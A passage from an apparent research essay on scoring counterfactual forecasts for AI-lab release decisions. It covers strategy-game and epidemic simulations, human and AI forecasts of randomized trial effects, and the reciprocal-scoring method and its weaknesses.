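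The later papers are mostly about methods. In *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021) set out a five-stage process and adapted it to five sets of FOCUS questions. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) put people into teams of three. Each team spent 12 hours analyzing a simulation and answered 18 questions. Each person listed at least five causes of the outcome, with the direction and size of each cause's influence, before making forecasts, and then revised those forecasts after a team discussion.

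Including people's earlier forecasts in the team's average, along with their revised ones, improved its error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who were more accurate about factual outcomes worsened the score by 0.0019, a tiny difference that may well be noise. But a lab that picks forecasters by their record on factual outcomes is hoping for a sizable improvement.

### Copying a saved game

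In June 2026 Lee and colleagues used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modeled on Civilization, to build a similar test for AI forecasters. They paused each game at turn 60 and gave the AI model a written report to forecast from. For an interventional question, where the experimenter imposes the condition, they copied the saved game, altered the copy and continued the game from there.

The two alterations were switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. The gold is a large gift. In one sample game, the leading civilization had 261 gold at turn 60, so the gift would have almost tripled its money.

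Each model made one forecast without knowing about the alteration and another after learning of it. Lee and colleagues compared both forecasts with what happened in the altered game. Learning of the alteration improved all nine models' scores, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, also received a placebo condition, one that changes nothing, to test whether the mere presence of an "if" affected its answers. Its Brier score was 0.165, close to the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the real switch to a republic, it scored 0.360, so it probably reacted to the content of the condition and not just to the phrasing. However, 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 to every question.

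It may seem odd that learning about a change helps when forecasts about the altered game are so much worse. The gains compare two forecasts about the same altered game, whereas the placebo test compares the altered game with the original. Suppose an event has a 20% chance in the original game and a 70% chance after the change. A forecaster who correctly says 20% for the original expects a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For the altered game, their expected score depends on how far they move:

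Staying at 20%: 0.7 × 0.3 + (0.2 − 0.7)² = 0.46

Moving to 30%: 0.7 × 0.3 + (0.3 − 0.7)² = 0.37

After learning about the change, the forecaster adjusts its predictions in the right direction, but not nearly enough. The score improves by 0.09 but is still more than twice as bad as in the original game.

Something like this may have happened to Opus 4.5, but it wasn't one of the nine models with published gains, so being told about the republic may not have helped it at all. Greater uncertainty in the altered game can't alone explain its score, because a forecaster who knew every true probability would expect to score 0.25 at worst. The 0.11 above that corresponds to a typical error of at least 33 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, since the June test compared forecasts with only one continuation of each game.

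A model's forecasts can also become more accurate even if it doesn't estimate the effect correctly. If its growth forecasts are too low in every game, telling it about 500 extra gold will raise them toward the truth, whether or not the gold makes much difference.

### Right direction, wrong size

In November Lee and colleagues published a larger version with 24 models, in which they replayed each situation about 1,000 times. For the interventional questions they used Starsim, a disease simulator, to set up four imaginary regions of 5,000 people that differed in how easily the disease spread. The models were given 20 days of infection data and had to forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or 60 if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21.

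All 23 models with complete answers did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. That baseline was easy to beat, because the vaccine cut the chance of infection from each exposure by 95%. Without a vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast from textbook epidemic equations.

The models seem to find the size of a change harder to predict than its direction. Lee and colleagues tested this in the game Freeciv, using conditional rather than causal questions. They told the models a fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization would lose three cities. Where the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but so often by the wrong amount that their accuracy didn't improve on average. A lab deciding whether to wait needs to know the size of the effect as well as its direction. The models had only a written report to work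 from and mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so a full AI forecaster might do better.

Even in a simulation, scoring each option separately can reward the wrong skill. In the rival example, the true probabilities are 0.65 and 0.55. A forecaster who answers 0.75 and 0.65 gets the effect right but is 10 points too high on both options. Another who answers 0.60 to both predicts no effect, yet gets the better score because each answer is only 5 points off. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their vaccine scores mix the ability to estimate the effect with the ability to estimate each option's probability. Since researchers can see both outcomes in a simulation, they could score the estimated difference directly, which would be a better test for a lab's purposes.

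There is less evidence about people. Lee and colleagues ran a pilot in June in which ten members of the public answered 24 questions about two Freeciv games, spreading their probability over five ranges for quantities such as a civilization's number of cities. Individuals averaged 0.171 on an error measure where lower is better, and their combined forecast scored 0.154. Even the combined forecast was no better than giving every range the same probability, which scored 0.152. None of the questions involved an intervention, and ten people are too few to conclude much from. Unlike the superforecasters in FOCUS, they also had no practice games.

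### From a game to a launch

Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that Civilization V resembles the real world in that many causes interact and feed back on each other, some moves are irreversible, and chance plays a part. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which also uses Freeciv, adds that forecasters see only part of the game world and that wars and changes of government occasionally upset its trends. The AI industry has all these features too.

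Karger could start from 300 examples of how civilizations fare, and the November results suggest that such examples are valuable. On Freeciv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, Lee and colleagues found that averaging the results of similar questions from other games beat all 24 models. A lab making a real deployment decision has no such practice runs, because it can't look up 50 earlier launches of similar models into the same market.

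The opponents also differ. Freeciv's computer players run the same program in every game, so a forecaster can learn how they tend to react to events, but a lab's rivals can change how they respond. A company that regretted rushing out a model after the last big launch may hold back after the next one. In June, Lee and colleagues warned that skill in Freeciv may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries, and suggested adding simulations in which AI agents play the roles of people. A lab could have such agents play its competitors, but it would still have to judge how closely their responses match those of the real companies.

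FOCUS forecasters could also see the entire board, but a lab has to guess how close its rival is to launching, which was the most important fact in the invented example.

There is little direct evidence on whether the skill transfers. Among 17 models that took both tests, Lee and colleagues found that those with better vaccine forecasts tended to do better on ForecastBench's real-world questions. The correlation was 0.45, but the 95% interval ran from −0.14 to 0.88, so there may be no relationship. They have better evidence that one error, setting upper estimates too low, carries over. Outcomes should exceed a model's 75th-percentile forecast about 25% of the time, but they did so 56% of the time in long-range Freeciv forecasts and 82% of the time in forecasts of historical US measles cases 20 weeks ahead. A lab could therefore use simulations more confidently to look for a forecaster's recurring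 errors than to certify its skill.

Don Moore, a psychologist who worked on the Good Judgment Project but not on FOCUS, told Quartz that he doubted how far the superforecasters' lessons would generalize. His research suggested that people who overcome overconfidence in one area may keep it in another. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock called the step from simulated worlds to the real one a "leap of faith." He said the ultimate validation would be for participants to reason better about real-world counterfactuals afterward. Nobody can score those, which is why IARPA turned to simulations. Tetlock also hoped that trainees would become better at conditional forecasts. Researchers can score some of those, but good scores wouldn't show that trainees had become better at judging effects.

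The best reply to these doubts is that, for one-time decisions, only simulations provide a true answer to score counterfactual forecasts against. Tetlock compared real-world counterfactual claims to a medical trial in which the researchers make up the control group's data. In a simulation, forecasters can at least find out whether they were wrong about the other option, and by how much.

He added at EA Global that questions like whether bednets help are easier, because researchers can run a trial with a real control group. A lab can't do that with the single launch of a new model. But researchers can ask forecasters to predict the results of other people's trials, then score the forecasts against the real-world effects.

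## Forecasts of effects that experiments later measured

In a randomized trial, researchers choose by lottery who gets an intervention and compare them with a control group who don't. Nobody can observe how the treated people would have done without the intervention, but because chance decided who got it, the control group's results show roughly what would have happened.

The lottery removes confounding. If many labs that usually hurry when a rival is close instead tossed a coin to decide whether to release or wait, close rivals would be equally common in both groups. The causal forecasts of 65% and 55% would then score better than the conditional ones, as in a simulation.

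The measured effect still contains some luck. If *f* is the forecast effect, *τ* the true effect and SE the trial's standard error (how far luck typically moves the result), a forecaster's squared error will average

(*f* − *τ*)² + SE²

With 50 labs on each side, the standard error in the rival example would be about 10 points. In about three trials out of ten, a forecaster who correctly predicted a 10-point effect would then score worse than one who predicted no effect.

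Researchers still can't use trials to score counterfactual forecasts about a particular case, because trials measure only average effects and nobody can observe the same person both with and without the intervention.

### How well people predict trials

Economists collect forecasts of this kind on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and ask people to predict its results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed the first 100 projects on the site, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

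Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. Academics were more accurate than other people, although expertise in a study's field made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. A comment that DellaVigna (2025) reposted attributes this to a subset of people who are persistently overconfident. If that is right, a lab that keeps records of people's forecasts could identify them. A lab that relied on its most confident forecaster would tend to get worse forecasts.

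DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, looked at a single experiment in more detail. Nearly 10,000 online workers did the same simple task under 18 conditions. Some conditions offered money, while others used psychological motivators such as comparisons with other workers. After seeing the results of three conditions, 208 academics predicted how much effort workers would put in under the other 15.

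The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and beat 96% of the individual academics. It missed by 5% of the average score, compared with 8% for individual forecasts. Because the score measures workers' total effort, an error that is small relative to the score can be large relative to the effect of a condition. If a condition raised effort by 10%, a 5% error would be half of the effect.

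Academics with more citations, a higher rank or publications on the topic were no more accurate, though the academics expected heavily cited colleagues to do better. Accuracy on one condition predicted accuracy on the others, so a lab would do better to choose forecasters by testing them than by reading their CVs.

A lab comparing two options may mainly want to know which has the larger effect. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, used forecasts from 863 experts on seven trials to compare 161 pairs of policies. Individual experts picked the more effective policy 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Otis also drew random groups from each trial's experts and averaged their forecasts. Groups of 30 were right 86% of the time, and 92% when the measured effects clearly differed.

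One of the trials tested ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden. A payment of about $24 raised the vaccination rate by just over 4 percentage points, while information about the vaccine's safety and efficacy raised it by 0.7. Individual experts ranked the two correctly 55% of the time, but groups of 30 did so nearly every time.

The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Otis drew all the groups from the same 52 experts, so the larger a group is, the more closely it matches the average of all 52. That average happened to be right. If it had been wrong, larger groups would have been wrong more often. The 161 pairs also overlap, because one trial can test several policies, and Otis did not adjust for this. The evidence amounts to only seven trials.

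Crowds of forecasters sometimes pick the wrong policy. In *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, McKenzie and Miguel describe a trial of three incentive schemes for community health workers in Sierra Leone. The most successful scheme was not the one most forecasters had expected.

### Sign, ranking and size

Forecasters can be good at predicting an effect's sign (whether an option raises or lowers the outcome), the ranking of several effects, or their size. These are separate skills. Suppose a lab is considering three ways to reduce the chance that a rival launches within nine months. The table gives invented effects, in percentage points:

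| | Wait six months | Limit access | Launch quietly | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reduction | 10 | 4 | 1 | |
| Forecaster A | 30 | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| Forecaster B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Forecaster C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Forecaster A gets every sign right and ranks the options perfectly, but all of A's forecasts are three times too large. Their correlation with the truth is still 1, the highest possible, because multiplying every forecast by three doesn't change the correlation. A's average error is twice that of C, who predicts no effect for any option. B has the smallest errors but wrongly ranks limiting access above waiting.

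If the three options had equal drawbacks, the lab should rely on A. But the drawbacks usually differ. Waiting six months gives up revenue and delays the benefits to users, while a quiet launch has much smaller drawbacks. When the safer option has larger drawbacks, the lab needs to know the size of the effect. For example, suppose the lab would limit access only if doing so cut the chance of a rival launch by at least 10 points. A's forecast of 12 points would lead it to limit access, although the true reduction is 4.

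The evidence that people can forecast experimental results is strongest for ranking. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, undergraduates, MBA students and online workers ranked the conditions as well as academics. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the academics. But the online workers were much worse at predicting how much effort each condition produced, mainly because they misjudged the overall level of effort.

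That error might not hurt a lab, since an error shared by both options cancels out when the lab compares them. On average, forecasters on the platform overestimated the difference between the options, which is more serious.

### A phone campaign in Pakistan

A trial in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province of Pakistan, shows how persistent this optimism can be. Members of the provincial assembly recorded phone messages for their constituents. Some calls included a question that people could answer by pressing a key, and some households later got a call about how the politician had responded to the answers. The trial found no significant effect on what people thought of their politician or the government, or on how likely they were to hold the politician to account. An earlier pilot with 1,200 households hadn't found one either.

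Researchers asked 280 experts, mostly university faculty and graduate students, to forecast the effects, and paid the most accurate ones. The average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects. This ratio overstates the experts' error, because the measured effects were so close to zero that even a modest forecast would be several times too large. It is more worrying that when the researchers told the experts that the pilot had found no effect and let them revise their forecasts, only those who claimed no expertise in the subject revised them as expected.

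The experts may have had a reason not to adjust their forecasts after a failed pilot. Researchers who go ahead with a full trial anyway may have fixed whatever went wrong, so their decision to continue is encouraging. But the non-experts could have reasoned the same way, and they did adjust their forecasts.

The experts also misjudged how many people would take part. On average they expected just over half of households to answer the phone, and just over half of those to answer the question. The first figure was too low and the second too high, with guesses off by about 25 points. Asking some of the experts about participation first, to remind them that many people ignore such calls, didn't lower their forecasts of the effects. A lab therefore can't assume that splitting its question into steps, such as whether rivals will notice, have the computing power and launch, will by itself make the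 final answer more realistic.

This is only one trial, and optimistic forecasts are furthest off when nothing works, as happened here. But McKenzie and Miguel mention other trials that found smaller effects than forecasters predicted, including trials of housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan and of three programs to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia.

Averaging forecasts cancels individual errors but not an error that everyone shares. GoodUI's *Experiment Estimation Study* covers 1,391 guesses about A/B tests, in which a website shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors. The typical person's guess was off by 2.7 percentage points, more than most of the real effects. Larger crowds were more precise, but crowds of every size guessed about 0.8 points too high.

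DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts toward realistic values and giving more weight to people with good records. For example, if earlier forecasts had averaged twice the measured effects, a lab could cut a forecast of 15 points to 7.5, which might change its decision. To choose the size of the correction, the lab would need past forecasts of similar effects and later measurements of those effects. Almost none exist for model releases, so the lab would have to base the correction on trials of cash payments and phone calls.

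### AI forecasts of trials

An AI model's training data may include a trial's results, in which case its "forecast" is partly recalled from that data. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports a test with this weakness, in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time across 319 published field experiments. GPT-4 did worse on studies about gender and on studies conducted outside the West.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took more care over leakage. She gave AI models the registered plans for studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked for the size of each effect. The models had no web access, and she tested each one only on papers released after its training data ended. She also searched for earlier talks or summaries that revealed results, and asked the models whether they remembered any results. They reported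 remembering none from the final sample, though they recognized some from papers she had already excluded. The models still beat a simple benchmark after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones each model forecast best, so a few leaked papers can't explain their accuracy.

The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome to compare effects on income with effects on, say, school attendance. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near 50%, one standard deviation is about 50 percentage points. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or between 2 and 3 points on such an outcome. Its average error was 0.098, or about 5 points. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 and an average error of 0.122.

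Some of these errors are small because the effects were small. Where standard errors were available, Vivalt subtracted their squares from the squared forecast errors to remove the trials' sampling error. This left a mean squared error of 0.0145 for Astra and 0.0383 for always predicting zero. The square roots are 0.12 and 0.20, so Astra's typical error was about 60% of the typical effect. A few badly forecast papers account for much of Astra's error.

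The 10-point effect in the rival example also happens to be about 0.20 standard deviations. An error of 0.12 standard deviations would be 6 points, so a forecaster this accurate might easily predict 4 or 16 points. A lab could use such a forecast to conclude that waiting probably helps, but often not to judge whether it helps enough to justify the delay.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the measured effect 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. A lab could therefore ask an AI forecaster for a range and rely less on the forecast when the range is wide. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that human forecasters' confidence, by contrast, is a poor guide to their accuracy.

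Vivalt didn't have people forecast the same questions. For one earlier experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions, GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. As with Forecaster A, these correlations don't show whether the predicted effects were the right size.

### When a model plays the participants

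Researchers can have an AI model simulate each participant's response with and without the intervention, then count the responses, instead of asking the model for the effect directly. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tried this on two vaccination trials, one in Ghana and one in Sweden. The Swedish trial seems to be the one in Otis's example.

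Four open-weight models, trained on related trials and surveys, simulated the Swedish payment and put its effect on vaccination at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Among the real participants used for the test, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, estimated 4.2 points, which is closer to the published result for the whole trial than to the result for the test group. GPT-4o was trained after the trial was published, so it may have reproduced the published result from its training data.

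Training the open-weight models on a pilot sample from the trial made their estimates much more sensible. Their typical error across the five Swedish interventions was still 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 points for predicting that none of the interventions had any effect.

These models predicted fairly well which Swedes would get vaccinated, reducing the squared error by 15% to 17% compared with giving everyone in a group the same probability. They could still miss the payment's effect because, as Batistoni and colleagues calculate, a 5-point effect changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. This is another reason not to pick an AI forecaster by its Brier score alone.

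Simulated participants have been better at predicting the direction of effects. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), they recovered the direction of people's responses in three foreign-policy experiments, though they could misjudge the size. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Labs need to know about interactions too, because they choose combinations, such as a later launch with wider access.

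Vivalt's results are much more encouraging than those of Batistoni and colleagues. She used newer and stronger models and asked them directly for the effect. It isn't clear which of these led to the better results, but a lab can easily do both.

### From a trial to a release

Most of these trials tested small interventions on many separate people. Paying one Swede to get vaccinated hardly affects whether someone in the control group does. A model release, however, reaches the whole industry at once. If half of the labs were randomly assigned to release a model and half to wait, the waiting labs' rivals would also respond to the other labs' releases, so the waiting labs would no longer show what happens without a release.

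There are also too few labs. In the Ghanaian trial, vaccination varied greatly from village to village, and the pilot had only ten or eleven villages for each intervention. The larger of two cash payments seemed to lower vaccination by 7 points in the pilot but raise it by 11 in the much larger test group. Hundreds of participants couldn't make up for the small number of villages. Similarly, a release may reach millions of users but provoke only a handful of competitors, and the lab in the rival example is asking about those competitors' decisions.

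Forecasters of trials can also draw on many earlier studies, but a lab planning a launch can't. The industry may also change before the launch has its effects. In the Gambian trial, a change of government, new European asylum laws and the pandemic cut irregular migration before the programs could, and local experts still greatly overestimated it. Long delays also seem to make effects harder to predict. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* cites research in which academics predicted the long-run effects of trials better than laypeople but worse than simple benchmarks.

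In the trials, Vivalt found that AI forecasts tended to be more accurate when the study's plan was longer. Studies with more detailed plans may simply be more predictable, but it takes little effort for a lab to apply the finding by writing a full description of each release option.

The trial record is most relevant to forecasts of how users will respond to a change the lab could randomize, such as a new warning or a usage limit. The lab can check these forecasts by trying the change on some users first. It can't test a rival's response to the launch this way, so it needs another way to tell good forecasts of that response from bad ones.

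## Scoring forecasts whose outcomes are never observed

A lab never sees what would have happened under the option it rejects, so it can't pay forecasters for being right about that option, and they have little reason to work hard on it. The lab also can't find out which forecasters are good at such forecasts. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, but rejected options provide no questions that can be scored.

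One way to score forecasts whose outcomes are never observed is to compare them with other forecasts. Karger and colleagues, who warned against interpreting conditional questions about mask mandates as causal, proposed reciprocal scoring. This method rewards forecasters for being close to the median forecast of an independent group of skilled forecasters.

### How reciprocal scoring works

A lab could use the method as follows:

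1. It recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Members of each team share their research. Each person then forecasts the chance of a rival launch if the lab releases now and if it commits to waiting.
3. The lab finds each team's median forecast for each option.
4. It pays each forecaster according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. The smaller the distance, the larger the payment.

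If the other team's median for waiting is 65%, a forecaster who answered 60% has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and one who answered 40% has an error of 0.0625. The lab can calculate these errors on the day the forecasts arrive, even for options it will reject.

Forecasters can't see the other team's answers, but they know its members are skilled and trying to get the question right. The forecasters' best guess at that team's answer should then be their own best guess at the truth.

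Forecasters might also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with little effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a large prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise. This game has three simple equilibria, or situations in which nobody can gain by changing only their own answer: all three say 0, all say 100 million, or all say 500 million. The organizer wants serious modeling, but the forecasters win the same prize if they all say 0.

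Two assumptions rule out the lazy answers. Anna always does the serious modeling, and the others know that at least one person will. Everyone also expects that people who do the modeling will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the modeling too, or they won't match Anna.

One diligent forecaster is enough here only because everyone loses the prize if there is a single mismatch. A median is much less sensitive to one person's answer. If eleven of the twelve people on the other team answer 0, their median is 0 whatever Anna says, so a forecaster who wants to be close to it should also answer 0. A lab that pays for closeness to a median therefore needs forecasters to believe that most of the other team is working hard. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes a similar danger, that good forecasters in a tournament with many poor ones will predict the poor forecasters' answers. This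 is why the method relies on superforecasters, who know that the others have strong records too.

The argument also doesn't depend on 500 million being correct. If serious modeling led everyone to 300 million, they would all say 300 million and win the prize.

### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions that would soon have answers. They asked people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the number of earthquakes. The analysis covered 1,284 participants, randomly assigned to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people with the most accurate forecasts would win $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided who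 won the prizes.

The researchers measured errors in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better. The median error was −0.52 in the reciprocal group, −0.53 in the Brier group and −0.34 in the control group. The control group's median isn't zero because a few very bad forecasts raised its average error. The difference between the reciprocal and Brier groups could easily be due to chance, but both were clearly more accurate than the control group.

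Participants also gave low and high estimates for each quantity. On a measure that included these, where lower is better, the control group scored −0.32, the reciprocal group −0.51 and the Brier group −0.61. The reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the Brier group. By this measure, reciprocal scoring achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that came from rewarding real accuracy.

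The reciprocal group seems to have forecast the events themselves rather than the panel's opinions. For new COVID-19 cases in India on June 30, the superforecaster panel's median was about 75,000, while the reciprocal group's was about 122,000, much closer to the Brier group's 118,000. This is reassuring about the participants' honesty, but it also means they weren't very good at predicting the panel.

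The superforecasters on the panel were competing for the best Brier scores, so they had a reason to be accurate. A lab's problem is harder because nobody on either team has that incentive when the lab asks about an option it may reject.

### Forecasts of 13 pandemic policies

Karger and colleagues had already used the full two-team method in August 2020, on questions that nobody could score. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks forecasting US COVID-19 deaths. They made separate forecasts for no new policy, for each of eleven individual measures, such as a federal mask mandate, and for each of two bundles of measures. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median.

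The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. The median estimate was that a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save 48,000 lives that year. The estimates were 27,500 for the stay-at-home order alone, 20,750 for the mask mandate and 7,500 for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people.

Some of the agreement was almost guaranteed. A bundle that includes a mask mandate should save at least as many lives as the mandate alone, and a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people at least as many as a ban on gatherings of more than 50. The teams also drew on published models and news stories available to both. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects, so a lab that needs the size would have to compare the teams' estimates directly.

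The estimated effect can also depend on how the lab computes it. The median forecast of deaths was 15,000 lower with a $20 billion vaccine prize than with no new policy, yet the median estimate of lives the prize would save was zero. This can happen because the two medians for total deaths may come from different forecasters. A lab should calculate each forecaster's difference between releasing and waiting, then take the median of those differences. It could also pay forecasters for closeness on that difference, since that is what it wants to estimate.

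After the tournament, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Seven respondents said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Others expected the other team to be biased or to lack some information.

The seven forecasters who misreported their beliefs estimated that their forecasts differed from those beliefs by 15% on average, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. But 15% of the 280,000 deaths in the teams' median forecast for 2020 is 42,000, more than the estimated effect of any single policy. If these forecasters shifted all their answers in the same direction, most of the gap would cancel out in comparisons between policies, but the survey doesn't show whether they did.

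### Comparing the ranking with later studies

Nobody can observe what the 13 policies would have done, but researchers later estimated the effects of similar ones. Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with a 2021 study of 114 European regions by Sharma and colleagues. Monrad co-wrote both papers. That study found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that strict mask rules were probably more effective than closing schools and universities. The forecasters agreed on both points. Other studies found relatively weak evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters also ranked near the bottom.

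The forecasts matched later research less well on the stay-at-home order. Forecasters considered it the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders helped more than other measures. Karger and colleagues suggest that their version of the order was much stricter than most American ones. *Mantic Monday 11/15* compared the ranking with a study by Brauner and colleagues and proposed a different reason. Brauner and colleagues had estimated what an order adds when specific restrictions are already in place, while the forecasters may have included the effect of those restrictions.

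Either explanation could be right. If a lab is just as vague about what it would do while waiting six months, two teams can give the same number for different reasons.

The blog post found the rest of the order roughly right but treats this as weak evidence of skill, because forecasters could have produced the same ranking by finding the best-known paper and repeating it. That would still be useful to a government in a hurry, but a lab planning a release usually has no such paper to find.

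### When both teams make the same mistake

Reciprocal scoring works only to the extent that agreement is a sign of accuracy. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model shows where this comes from. A forecaster who reports *f* gets a payoff of

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − C(*e*)

Here θ is the true answer, *f̄* is the average of the other forecasts, and C(*e*) is the burden of effort *e* on the forecaster. The weight α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for agreement. The forecaster's best report is the average of their estimates of θ and *f̄*, weighted by α and π. The model assumes that each forecaster gets separate, unbiased information about θ, and that more effort makes this information more precise. Under those assumptions the two estimates are equal, so the forecaster reports their estimate of θ. A larger prize leads the forecaster to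 put in more effort.

Now suppose that everyone's information is wrong by the same amount *b*, perhaps because they all read the same misleading article. Each forecast equals θ + *b* plus an individual error with variance σ². If the other team is large, its median will be close to θ + *b*. The forecaster's expected squared errors are then about

Distance from the other team's median: σ²

Distance from the truth: σ² + *b*²

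The shared error disappears from the first line, so the payments are the same whether *b* is zero or 30 percentage points.

In the example of the lab that hurries when its rival is close, the causal forecast of a rival launch if the lab waits is 55%, but forecasters who treat waiting as evidence that the rival is far behind will answer 40%. If both teams make this mistake, they will agree almost perfectly. A forecaster who correctly believes 55% but expects the other team to say 40% loses 0.15² = 0.0225 by reporting 55%. If that forecaster cares equally about the truth and the prize, the best report is 47.5%.

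The pandemic tournament produced a shared error of this kind. The forecasters' median for US deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. If a policy prevents a fixed share of deaths, it saves more lives in a worse pandemic, so the forecasters may have underestimated the policies' effects as well. Even good forecasters are sometimes surprised, though, and an error in total deaths needn't change the ranking of policies.

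The trials discussed earlier suggest that forecasters share an error in the opposite direction when they estimate effects, so two independent teams could easily agree on an effect twice as large as the real one.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions, and they consider this a worse problem for forecasts of policies because nobody can ever check those against reality. They recommend asking a reciprocal question alongside every question that will have an answer. A lab could do this for the option it takes. If its teams' medians turn out too high release after release, they are probably too high for the rejected options too. The lab still couldn't detect an error in the estimated effect of waiting, because it would see the outcome of only one option in each comparison.

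The choice of forecasters can matter more than the scoring. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of human extinction and other catastrophes, with reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Neither group changed its forecasts much during four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated others' long-range forecasts, so reciprocal scoring would penalize them even if they were right about the risk.

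The track records of the experts and superforecasters don't settle which group is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. If a lab drew both of its teams from one group, they might agree closely on a different answer than two teams from the other group would. It would be safer to include both groups and treat a gap between them as a warning.

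The problem can be extreme with AI forecasters. Two teams of copies of the same model would agree because they share the same training, not because they had found the truth independently. Different models may also share errors. For example, Lee and colleagues found that AI models tended to set their upper estimates too low. Two teams of such models could score very well against each other's forecasts and still give a lab far too little warning of a bad outcome.

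### Private information, laziness and collusion

If a forecaster knows something important that the other team doesn't, reciprocal scoring gives them a reason to ignore it, because the other team's median won't reflect it. Karger and colleagues reply that teams should be large and share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

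With a team of twelve, as in the pandemic tournament, that chance is 28%. The calculation also assumes that anyone could find the fact. If a forecaster has heard from a friend at a rival company that its model is nearly ready, 50 outsiders may have almost no chance of learning it. Even if one of them does, they have to convince enough teammates to move the median. A lab can solve part of this problem by giving both teams the same briefing, including its unpublished test results, but the briefing can't cover what only one forecaster knows.

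The researchers suggest discouraging laziness by recruiting people who value their reputations, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions, and having outside judges reward the best explanations. The last idea seems especially useful to a lab, which can check the arguments in the explanations itself.

Collusion is a simpler danger, since two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number and both collect the prize. The proposed defenses are to keep team membership anonymous, monitor the discussions, and use more than two teams or compare each person with randomly chosen members of other teams. None of these is foolproof, and anonymity would be hard to keep if the lab needed a few specialists who all know each other.

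### Why paying for agreement can hide information

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, which rewards people based on how their answers compare with other people's. The simplest version, which pays two people for giving similar answers, has a flaw.

Say everyone starts out believing that there is a 50% chance that a rival would launch if the lab waited. Each forecaster then gets a private tip that is right 70% of the time. A forecaster whose tip points to a launch should believe 70%. But the other person's tip agrees with theirs only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the other person is honest, their average answer will be

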